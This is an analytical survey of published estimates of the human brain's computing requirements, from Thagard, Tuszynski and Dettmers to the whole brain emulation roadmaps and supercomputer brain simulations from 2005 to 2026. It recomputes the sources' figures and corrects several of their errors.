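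The first line contains an error. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, which would raise the total to 10^26. The million in the second line is a guess at how many neurons one neuron can influence through hormones. Thagard admitted he didn't know how to estimate this number and said only that it must be huge.

Neither line includes a rate, so the result is "per second" only if every protein uses all million connections once a second. Hormones act too slowly and too broadly for that, and some of the messengers that neurons release outside their synapses have effects lasting hours or days. Counting the hormonal links separately would give 10^11 × 10^6, or 10^17. A program that updated each link once a minute would need only about 2×10^15 operations per second.

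The estimate therefore depends on treating every protein as a processor, which Thagard conceded might not be legitimate. He fell back on the weaker claim that the brain has more computing elements than neurons. The figure of a billion proteins also applies to cells in general, so by the same count a liver cell would have as many processors as a neuron.

He concluded that computers were much further from the brain's raw power than Kurzweil and Moravec believed. But the delay is modest on Kurzweil's schedule. If computers reached 2×10^16 in 2020 and doubled in power every year, they would reach 10^23 about 22 years later and 10^26 about 32 years later.

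Thagard also doubted that the software would write itself, because evolving programs need someone to supply a measure of success. People get theirs from emotions, which depend on brain chemistry. He expected machines to excel in particular areas, as Deep Blue had in chess, without acquiring the full range of human abilities.

### Microtubules as memory

The highest of the three figures comes from Tuszynski (2006), a physicist at the University of Alberta. Microtubules are thin tubes of protein that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for the cargo moving around inside it. He treated the changing states of a microtubule as stored information and calculated as follows:

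- Each microtubule holds about 100 kilobytes.
- Each neuron holds a gigabyte, which implies 10,000 microtubules.
- 10^9 bytes × 10^10 neurons = 10^19 bytes for the brain.
- The states change about once a nanosecond, or 10^9 times per second, which gives 10^28 FLOP/s.

Tuszynski called this estimate conservative. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff had proposed that microtubules perform quantum computation, but Tuszynski largely set their theory aside because he wanted to show how much computing power classical physics alone would allow. He closed by discussing the future use of microtubules to manufacture wires, sensors and tiny robots, and did not follow his estimate with an AI forecast. Later tables give conflicting values for both his estimate and Thagard's.

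The last step of the calculation converts memory into speed by counting one floating point operation each time a byte changes. By that rule, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a 3 gigahertz clock would perform about 5×10^19 FLOP/s, over 100 times as many as the Fugaku supercomputer. Heat constantly makes all molecules jostle and change shape. Such a change is a step in a computation only if it depends on earlier states in an orderly way and affects something later.

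### A convolutional network in every neuron

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, tried to update Kurzweil's estimate. The most important discovery he wanted to include was that dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, as well as carry signals to the cell body. In 2013, researchers found evidence that these spikes help neurons in the visual system respond to particular features of an image.

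Dettmers compared a neuron with a convolutional network, a type of program widely used to recognise images. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input and passes the results through several layers. He argued that a neuron's dendrites filter incoming signals in much the same way, across both their branches and a short stretch of time. With his values for an average neuron, the multiplication is:

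- 86 billion neurons × 200 spikes per second × 10,000 synapses = 1.7×10^17
- 1.7×10^17 × 5 time steps at each synapse = 8.6×10^17
- 8.6×10^17 × (50 dendrites × 5 branches × 5 time steps) = 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s

The first line is an ordinary synapse-count estimate that uses Kurzweil's high firing rate. The factors for dendrites and time steps then multiply it by 6,250.

Dettmers based the five time steps on how long people take to recognise an object, usually 80 to 200 milliseconds, or 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. But five video frames last 167 milliseconds, while spikes at 200 per second are 5 milliseconds apart, so the calculation uses two different time scales.

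Byrnes made a more serious objection in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021). Multiplying synapses by branches counts a separate calculation for every possible pair of synapse and branch, although most synapses are nowhere near most branches. A program could instead process each synapse once, add up the results on each branch, and pass those totals to the cell body. That takes about 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250, about 240 times fewer.

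Byrnes thought the time steps were unnecessary too. A program can keep a running record of the neuron's state instead, which saves most of another factor of 25. It can also skip synapses that have been silent for the last few hundred milliseconds, as most have, which saves a factor of about 10. All his changes together lower the estimate by a factor of about 50,000, to around 2×10^16. He asked readers not to treat this as his own estimate, because he meant only to show that 10^21 was unjustified. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident of this criticism than ever.

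The effect of multiplying is clearest in the cerebellum, where Dettmers thought almost all of the brain's computation takes place. He assumed that each Purkinje cell there has 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, with 10 branches per dendrite. By his formula, the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells would need 5×10^20 FLOP/s, almost half of the whole brain's total, though they are only about 0.1 percent of its neurons. With Byrnes's first two changes, they would need about 2×10^15 FLOP/s.

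Dettmers called his figure a lower bound because he had left out a dozen other processes, including gene regulation and the activity of proteins and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). But these omissions make it a lower bound only if he did not overestimate the processes he included.

### From 2037 to never

To turn the estimate into a date, Dettmers started from the Tianhe-2 supercomputer in China. He used its score of 0.58×10^15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that involves a lot of communication between processors, because he thought the usual rankings exaggerated what supercomputers could do in practice. Reaching 1.075×10^21 would take 21 doublings:

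| Time per doubling | Date |
|---|---|
| About one year, which he called Moore's law | 2037 |
| 1.8 years, his average for the previous 60 years | 2053 |
| 3 years, the rate for network connections | 2078 |

He considered the last date the most realistic, and thought even a date after 2100 was plausible because deep learning needs more communication than the benchmark measures. He therefore thought a singularity this century was unlikely. If the brain needs only 2×10^16, reaching that figure from the same starting point takes about five doublings, which would be complete in 2031 even at the slowest rate.

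Dettmers later became more pessimistic without revising the estimate. In November 2017, he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would take at least a century. In a comment on the forum LessWrong about five years after the original post, he called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that chips were approaching limits set by the size of atoms, the removal of heat and the speed of light, and he expected at most another hundredfold improvement. His strict definition of AGI ruled out silly mistakes that a competent person would not make. He accepted much earlier dates for machines that merely solved problems better than people on average.

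The claim "physically impossible" is hard to defend on the brain estimate alone. Carlsmith prices a V100 chip, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s, at about $10,000. Ten million of them would have provided 10^21 FLOP/s in 2020 for $100 billion, an enormous sum but not a physical barrier. The difficulty would have been getting so many chips to work on one problem, which is why Dettmers emphasized networking so heavily.

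In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers no longer relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He argued that graphics chips had stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-off gains such as less precise arithmetic, and that AI companies could afford only one or two more years of scaling up. Between Nvidia's RTX 3080 of 2020 and its RTX 5080 of 2025, 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar rose by only about 30 percent, which partly supports his claim about chips. However, the newer card is up to 32 times faster in four-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so the one-off gains were large. He also now required AGI to do physical work, so no amount of progress in mathematics or programming would be enough.

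### The energy these estimates require

The brain's power supply is a check on all three figures. If each operation erases one bit, Landauer's principle implies the following minimum power:

| Estimate | Operations per second | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | 1.075×10^21 | 3 watts |
| Thagard, as published | 10^23 | 300 watts |
| Thagard, with the multiplication corrected | 10^26 | 300 kilowatts |
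| Tuszynski | 10^28 | 30 megawatts |

Only the first estimate fits within the brain's 20 watts, and even that one would require the brain to operate within a factor of seven of the physical limit. Each jump in Merkle's energy calculation uses more than a million times that limit. A reader mentioned the same limit in a comment on the 2015 post, where Dettmers had already agreed that an estimate based on energy would be very good.

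Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than the limit from Landauer's principle allows, though he does not consider the argument from that principle conclusive. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

### Which details count

The brain's tasks may not depend on all the details of a complicated process. Dettmers discussed a version of this objection that he associated with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. A full description of how a bird flies is extremely complex, but an aeroplane flies well using a simple principle, the flow of air around a wing. Similarly, much of what proteins do in a neuron may be to build the cell and keep it alive, so a machine could do without it.

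Dettmers saw some truth in this, but asked, "Where do we draw the line?" He argued that we can't say which details are safe to leave out because nobody knows how the brain learns. He also argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them thoroughly. A reader of Byrnes's post replied that evolution was optimising under constraints that computers don't share, since a brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through the birth canal.

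Some later evidence supports the view that single neurons are complex. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* describes an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in which researchers trained an artificial network to imitate one simulated neuron. The network needed five to eight layers, more than the two layers of convolution in Dettmers's comparison. The experiment measured how many layers it takes to copy the neuron's behaviour in detail, but did not test how much of that behaviour a brain needs to see or reason.

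Thagard had evidence that chemistry affects thinking. Caffeine, which blocks one of the brain's chemical messengers, can help people solve problems, and good moods seem to make thinking more flexible by raising dopamine. He acknowledged that little direct evidence linked the highest levels of problem solving to specific chemicals. The effects he described depend on the amount of a chemical across many cells, and a program could represent that amount with a few numbers for each region of the brain. He did not think models of the mind had to be molecular, and compared them to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes.

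In the discussion of *No software/hardware separation in the brain*, one participant thought a simulation could summarise the secondary mechanisms and still behave normally, differing from the original person no more than a severe lack of sleep would change that person. The reply was that each mechanism depends on others, down to the movement of individual energy-carrying molecules, so a simulation either leaves out some causes of behaviour or has to include ever more detail. No experiment has settled how much a simulation can leave out.

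This uncertainty is a reason not to rule out high estimates, but it does not make them minimums. As another reader of Byrnes's post argued, Dettmers could show that human-level AI is out of reach only by proving that no method could achieve it with less computing power. Another thought Dettmers's analysis would be much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation.

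## The 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap and its successors

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the computing power needed for eight of them. They did not settle on one figure because nobody knew at the time how detailed a model of a particular brain would have to be to behave like the original.

Whole brain emulation depends on an assumption that the 2008 roadmap called scale separation, which is that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which the details do not affect behaviour. Computers have this property. A program's result depends on the bits, so an emulator can ignore the exact currents in the transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones. Emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level, and otherwise the computing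 power required depends on where the level lies.

### Recomputing the levels

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things a program has to track, the FLOPs needed to update one of them, and the number of updates per second:

| Level | What the program tracks | Number | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | Product | Roadmap's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Network populations | Links between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
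| 4. Spiking network | Connections between single neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^19 | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Small segments of neurons | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of those proteins | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
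| 9. Distribution of complexes | Their locations within the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | Every molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^43 |

Levels 1 and 2, which model the mind or brain as a set of large modules, have no figure because nobody knew how much computing power each module would need. Level 11, quantum interactions, has no figure either.

The network-population model replaces 10^11 neurons with 10^8 groups of about a thousand and stores only each group's average activity. Moravec had also considered neurons in groups of about a thousand, and his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is within a factor of ten of the estimate in this row.

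A spiking network tracks every neuron separately and updates every connection once a millisecond. The roadmap gives a figure of 10^18 for this, but its inputs multiply to 10^19. The mistake is probably in the multiplication rather than the inputs, since the roadmap's table of memory requirements also has 10^15 connections. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the lower figure without correcting it.

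Most of the computation in a spiking network goes to updating silent connections. If the program skipped those, the connections would need only 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s at an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Updating the 10^11 neurons every millisecond, at the same ten FLOPs per update, would add another 10^15 FLOP/s. A well-written spiking model could therefore need little more computation than the much cruder population model.

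For the electrophysiology level, the program divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, short segments that each have their own voltage, currents and ion channels. The whole brain then has about 10^15 compartments. Updating each one 10^4 times per second, at 1,000 FLOPs per update, requires 10^22 FLOPs per second. But the roadmap's figure is 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, and a millisecond contains ten updates. Taken literally, that figure gives a total of 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3, or 10^21, FLOPs per second.

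The metabolome row adds about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom count each concentration separately in this row, but in the electrophysiology row they count each compartment once, even though it has ten changing quantities. Counting those quantities separately would raise the electrophysiology figure to 10^23, so this difference accounts for a factor of ten in the gap between the two rows.

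At the level of single molecules, the program would move 10^25 molecules forward by a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) at a time. Every level from electrophysiology down to this one uses the same 1,000 FLOPs per update, a round number that was not measured for each kind of model. The whole rise from 10^22 to 10^43 FLOPs per second therefore comes from tracking more things and updating them more often.

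An emulated person would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the body would take roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that, and left both out of their totals as negligible. That is reasonable for every level except network populations, where the virtual world might need about half as much computing power as the brain.

### The workshop poll

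The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants, three of whom, Merkle, Leitl and Freitas, had published synapse-count estimates in the 1980s and 1990s. Others included John Fiala and Kenneth Hayworth, who worked on imaging brain tissue with electron microscopes, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Toby Ord.

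In an informal poll on how much detail emulation needs, the consensus was levels 4 to 6. Two people were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers knew what to leave out. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that a full account of the brain's computation probably required at least the detail of level 6.

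The poll is weak evidence because it was small, people at a workshop on brain emulation were likely to think emulation feasible, and no experiment had tested any of the levels on a whole brain. The consensus also leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved, since the roadmap's estimates for levels 4 to 6 range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

### From levels to dates

Sandberg and Bostrom then asked when a $1 million computer could run an emulation at each level. They estimated that the computing power a dollar buys was rising tenfold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputers, or every 6.4 years, based on ordinary computers. Like Kurzweil, they did not think exact figures were necessary, since a tenfold error changes the date by only about five years.

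The dates from the faster trend contain a larger error. They start from 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the speed of the Roadrunner supercomputer, but the roadmap itself puts Roadrunner's price at about $100 million. A million dollars would have bought only 10^13. Reaching 10^18 from there takes five tenfold increases, or 18.5 years, which gives 2026 and not 2019. The table corrects all the dates in this way, using the roadmap's own formula:

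| Level | FLOP/s | Faster trend, as published | Faster trend, for $1 million | Slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network populations | 10^15 | 2008 | 2015 | 2023 |
| Spiking network, as published | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 |
| Spiking network, corrected | 10^19 | – | 2030 | 2049 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2052 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2118 | 2201 |

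Hardware has since improved at a rate between the two trends. In January 2025, $1 million bought a thousand Nvidia RTX 5080 cards, not counting the computers needed to run them. Together the cards perform about 5.6×10^16 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about 36 times the slower trend's prediction for that price and a seventh of the faster trend's. Supercomputers provide less computing power per dollar. El Capitan, an American machine of 2024, performs 1.74×10^18 FLOP/s. At $600 million, a typical price for such a machine, that is 2.9×10^15 FLOP/s per million dollars, less than three times the slower trend's prediction.

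A million dollars has therefore bought enough computing power for the network-population model since at least 2020, but it doesn't yet buy enough for a spiking network. Even if the cards' price-performance has doubled every 16 months since January 2025, the rate Kurzweil reported, $1 million buys about 1.5×10^17 FLOP/s in late 2026. That is about a seventh of the published requirement for a spiking network and a seventieth of the corrected one. The 2019 date was wrong, but 2042 is still possible, and the actual date may be earlier.

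With a bigger budget, speed is no longer an obstacle to simulating spiking networks. In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that can in theory perform over 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, ten times the corrected requirement. An electrophysiological model, at 10^22 FLOP/s, would need a hundred such clusters.

The roadmap's forecast for memory looks worse. A spiking network needs eight bytes for each of 10^15 connections, or 8 petabytes, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy that much by 2019. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes. Its memory is fast and expensive, so the comparison overstates the forecast's error, but a model that updates every connection a thousand times a second needs fast memory. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in an appendix that the time needed to fetch data from memory was improving only tenfold every 19 years, so updating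 everything in a full memory would take longer and longer.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The roadmap gave a date for each level but no overall forecast. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, produced one by treating the level as unknown. His program generated 100,000 possible futures. For each one it did the following:

- It picked a level of detail at random, centred on electrophysiology because of the workshop poll, and took the computing requirement from the roadmap.
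- It picked a budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
- It picked a curve for future computing power, fitted to historical data and levelling off eventually.
- It picked dates for when researchers would be able to scan a brain and to turn the scan into a working model.

Emulation arrived in a scenario when the last of these requirements was met. The median date was 2064, with half of the successful scenarios between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent of them before 2040. Computing power was the last requirement met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers levelled off before they were fast enough.

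The median depends heavily on the hardware curve. When Sandberg replaced the levelling-off curve with a plain exponential, the median moved later, to 2115. Although an exponential never levels off, this one followed the slow long-run average, while the levelling-off curve picked up the faster progress after 2000. With a different set of historical data, the median was 2059 and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck.

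Sandberg also concluded that emulation was unlikely to be feasible if it needed more than "10^27 MIPS", which he described as roughly the proteome level. The units must be a mistake, because the roadmap's figure for the proteome is 10^26 FLOP/s, while 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, which is above every level except single molecules.

He warned that the results mostly combined his own guesses. The model added no evidence about how much computing a brain needs, but it made explicit the consequences of not knowing the level. It also added energy as a constraint. Most scenarios used far more power per emulation than a biological brain does, and some used more than the world's electricity supply.

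### The 2023 workshop

Sandberg co-chaired a second Oxford workshop on 22 and 23 May 2023. About thirty people attended, including Hanson, Hayworth and Koene, who had also been at the first. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the organisers wanted to know whether emulation could arrive early enough to make advanced AI safer, because many people now expected such AI sooner.

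In his talk *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) divided the hardware requirements into processors, memory and the connections between machines, and argued that estimates often overlook the connections. He thought the total might be less daunting than people assumed if a model of the brain's circuits was enough for an emulation.

Andregg put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. Martins and colleagues calculated in 2012 that 5.5×10^16 bits per second arrive at the brain's synapses, and equipment to carry that much traffic would cost $550 million at Andregg's price. The real cost should be much lower, because many connections are local and would stay within one machine, and a single message can report a spike to thousands of synapses. But the roadmap's FLOP/s figures do not include this cost.

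Other speakers questioned whether the levels include the right things. Renaud Jolivet, who studies brain cells, argued that models wrongly ignore glia. Barry Bentley discussed the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists have mapped completely. Synapses connected only about 1 percent of the neuron pairs whose activity was correlated, which he took as a sign that chemicals spreading outside synapses matter. Two neurons can also be correlated because both receive signals from a third, so this doesn't show that a synapse-based model would fail. If Bentley is right, though, a spiking network would also have to model those chemicals, and the extra computing power needed would depend on how finely a program has to track them.

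### The 2025 report

Niccolò Zanichelli, one of the 2023 speakers, later helped write the fullest update of the roadmap, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report sets aside the molecular levels and works out two cases. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with detailed ion channels, and synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. Five compartments is far fewer than the roadmap's 10,000 per neuron, so even the complex case falls between the roadmap's levels 4 and 5.

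Both cases leave out the brain's glia, its slower chemical signals, and long-term changes in its synapses. A person emulated this way could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues warned that neither case is an upper bound.

Their preprint came out in October 2025 and the final version in January 2026. The online summary of the final version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts a human-scale model at about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The speed is the same as the corrected figure for the roadmap's spiking network, so seventeen years of neuroscience and a more careful count of operations did not change the estimate implied by the roadmap's own inputs.

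The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the new figures vary widely. The preprint estimates that a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the final version gives 5×10^15 to 10^16, which is 50 to 100 times more. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 companion essay by Schons, estimates 1 million to 10 million operations per second for a simple neuron, or about 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons, but one of its footnotes gives 10^19 for the human brain.

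Zanichelli and colleagues also considered programs that skip silent synapses, and found that these cut the computing requirement by several orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks if many neurons fire at once, because tracking the spikes then requires extra computation. Detailed models of ion channels are hard to write this way, since their voltages change continuously.

The biggest change since 2008 is in which part of the hardware limits emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected sufficient memory to be affordable well before sufficient processing speed, and named computing power as one of the two most likely obstacles to emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory was the tighter limit. Peak processing speed had been growing threefold every two years, while the speed of memory grew only 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as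 fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

Each H100 chip in Colossus performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and holds 80 gigabytes. If data transfer caused no delays, 10,000 of them would be fast enough to run the human-scale model, but storing its 1 to 3 petabytes would take between 12,500 and 37,500. Schons estimates 20,000 chips and expects them to spend most of their time moving data.

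Schons nevertheless regards hardware as a secondary problem, because nobody has the measurements needed to set the model's parameters. In *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded at most half of them at once, and only for a few minutes. He guesses that the first human emulation could run by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

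## Brain simulations on supercomputers and neuromorphic chips, 2005–2026

Researchers have been simulating networks with as many neurons as a human brain since 2005. Nearly all of these networks use very simple neurons, much like the simpler of Zanichelli and colleagues' two cases. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, so the programs connect the neurons at random, in proportions that match anatomical measurements.

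| Year | Who and on what machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Izhikevich, 27 processors | 10^11 | almost 10^15 | Simple spiking | 4.3 million |
| 2009 | IBM, Dawn | 1.6×10^9 | 8.6×10^12 | Simple spiking, synapses that learn | 83 to 1,000 |
| 2012 | IBM, Sequoia | 5.3×10^11 | 1.4×10^14 | Neurons of a planned chip | 1,542 |
| 2013 | RIKEN and Jülich, K computer | 1.7×10^9 | 1.0×10^13 | Simple spiking | 2,400 |
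| 2025 | Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9×10^6 | 2.6×10^10 | Many compartments | about 32 |
| 2026 | CerebroSim, LineShine | 8.6×10^10 | 10^14 | Simple spiking, fixed synapses | not stated |

### A human-sized network on 27 processors

The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished the first of these simulations on 27 October 2005. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reprints his description. The network represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square, along with the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. A cluster of 27 ordinary processors took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity.

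Storing 10^15 connections at even one byte each would have required a petabyte of memory. Izhikevich's program instead regenerated the connections at each step. A random number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence, so the program could recompute each neuron's connections when needed.

In 50 days, 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz complete about 3.5×10^17 clock cycles, or 350 per synapse for the whole simulated second. That is about a third of a cycle per synapse for each simulated millisecond. The program therefore can't have updated every synapse every millisecond, as the roadmap's spiking network does, and must have skipped the silent ones.

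The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from real brains, and groups of its neurons moved between active and quiet states. Izhikevich claimed only that the model was the size of a human brain. The model did not include learning at its synapses, and it simulated one second of activity, which is too short to test much else.

### The cat-scale simulation

In 2009 an IBM group under Dharmendra Modha ran a smaller network much faster. *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, describes the group's simulations on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The largest simulated network had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex, so IBM called it "cat-scale". When the researchers stimulated the network, activity spread through its layers in a pattern similar to that seen in animal experiments.

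Modha (2009), in the announcement on his website, extrapolated from this run to a human cortex. His inputs give:

- Dawn's speed of 0.5×10^15 FLOP/s × 83, to reach real time = 4×10^16 FLOP/s
- 4×10^16 ÷ 0.045, because the model was about 4.5 percent of human scale = 9×10^17 FLOP/s

Modha put the requirement at over 10^18 FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory, and thought a machine of that size might make a near real-time simulation possible in 2019. The same announcement describes the run as 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, which would raise the requirement to between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s. In 2022, Frontier, in the United States, became the first supercomputer to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard benchmark.

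The announcement infuriated Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led the Blue Brain project, a rival attempt to simulate brain tissue. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters, calling the work a scam and a "mass deception of the public". According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax* (2009), he thought it did not even reach the level of an ant's brain. He objected on technical grounds that IBM had used point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses. He argued that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points.

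Blue Brain divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so Markram was right that IBM's neurons were much cruder than his. But the charge of deception is harder to support. Modha's announcement described the neurons as single-compartment and said that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he also corrected journalists who left out the word "scale". The paper had won a Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards advances in high-performance computing rather than neuroscience. The simulation was such an advance because it spread the work across 147,456 processors whose loads differed by only 0.3 percent.

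The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram had also cast doubt on his own project. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, Seung pointed out that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain. Neither group had a well-defined test of whether it was getting closer to one. Blue Brain had realistic neurons, but more detail in the neurons doesn't help if the wiring between them is wrong. The simulation connected neurons wherever a random process brought their axons and dendrites together, and researchers had already found real connections that broke this rule.

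### Markram's own estimates

Earlier in 2009, Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, the same date Modha's extrapolation gave. In 2012 he estimated that it would need about 10^18 operations per second, which also matched Modha's figure, although Markram's model neurons took far more computation. The estimates probably agree mainly because the industry expected its next generation of supercomputers, the exascale machines, to run at 10^18 operations per second.

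In 2018 Markram estimated 4×10^29 for a real-time simulation at the molecular level. This is close to the roadmap's 10^30 for a model that tracks where protein complexes are within the cell, and 13 orders of magnitude below its 10^43 for every single molecule. Markram's estimate differs from his earlier figure by a factor of 400 billion because the two describe different simulations, not because he corrected the earlier one.

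### Sequoia and the K computer

IBM's next large simulation, in 2012, imitated a chip more than a brain. The company was designing TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip whose cores each have 256 neurons and a grid of 256 by 256 possible connections. KurzweilAI's *human-scale neural network simulation* reports that IBM simulated 2.084 billion such cores on Sequoia, another Livermore machine. At 256 neurons per core, the simulation had about 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain. Each neuron had about 256 synapses, for a total of 1.37×10^14, whereas a real neuron has thousands. IBM stated that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain.

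In 2013 researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and the Jülich research centre in Germany used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. The machine's 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The network was random and was meant to test the limits of the computer and of NEST, a widely used simulation program. Markus Diesmann of Jülich described the run as about 1 percent of a human brain and expected exascale computers to simulate a whole one.

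Modha's method of extrapolation can be applied to all four of these runs, using the same target of 10^14 synapses in real time. Izhikevich's processors count here as doing one operation per clock cycle:

| Run | Machine's operations per second | Slowdown | Synapses | Speed needed for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 8×10^10 | 4.3 million | 10^15 | 3.5×10^16 |
| IBM, 2009 | 5×10^14 | 83 | 8.6×10^12 | 5×10^17 |
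| IBM, 2012 | 2×10^16 | 1,542 | 1.4×10^14 | 2×10^19 |
| K computer, 2013 | 10^16 | 2,400 | 1.0×10^13 | 2×10^20 |

The results differ by a factor of several thousand, even though all of these simulations use simplified neurons. Some of the difference comes from firing rates, learning rules and the length of each time step. Much of the rest probably comes from idle hardware. Izhikevich's 27 processors had few others to exchange spikes with, while each of the K computer's processors had to coordinate with tens of thousands. An estimate extrapolated from a machine's rated speed therefore reflects how well a particular program uses that machine, and can far exceed the arithmetic the model requires.

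### The latest runs

By the mid-2020s supercomputers could hold a human-scale network, and a different group could run detailed neurons by the million.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into small blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter on MRI scans, and used another kind of scan to set how strongly the blocks connect. The core computation took roughly 2,900 seconds, but they do not state how much brain activity that covered.

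The run performed 2.4×10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the 2.2×10^18 combined peak of the 18,432 nodes it used. Sending and delivering spikes is the main reason for the low figure. The average message between processes was 357 bytes, but the network links work efficiently only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Delivering a spike also means fetching a synapse from somewhere in memory to do one small piece of arithmetic on it.

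Feng and colleagues also brought back Izhikevich's method of regenerating connections. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 percent of the original. Regeneration works only for synapses that never change, because a computer can recompute a random connection from its seed but has to store a synapse that has learned something. Feng and colleagues kept the simulation's 100 trillion synapses fixed because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain.

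They present the system as a practical tool for studying brain disorders. As evidence, they show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four blocks, which fire steadily in a normal version of the model and more irregularly in an epileptic one. They acknowledge that the simulation's output does not yet match the signals in brain scans. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a network of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, run on 14,012 graphics chips, that reproduced the resting signals from a person's brain scans. But the team had adjusted the model to fit scan data, so some agreement was to be expected.

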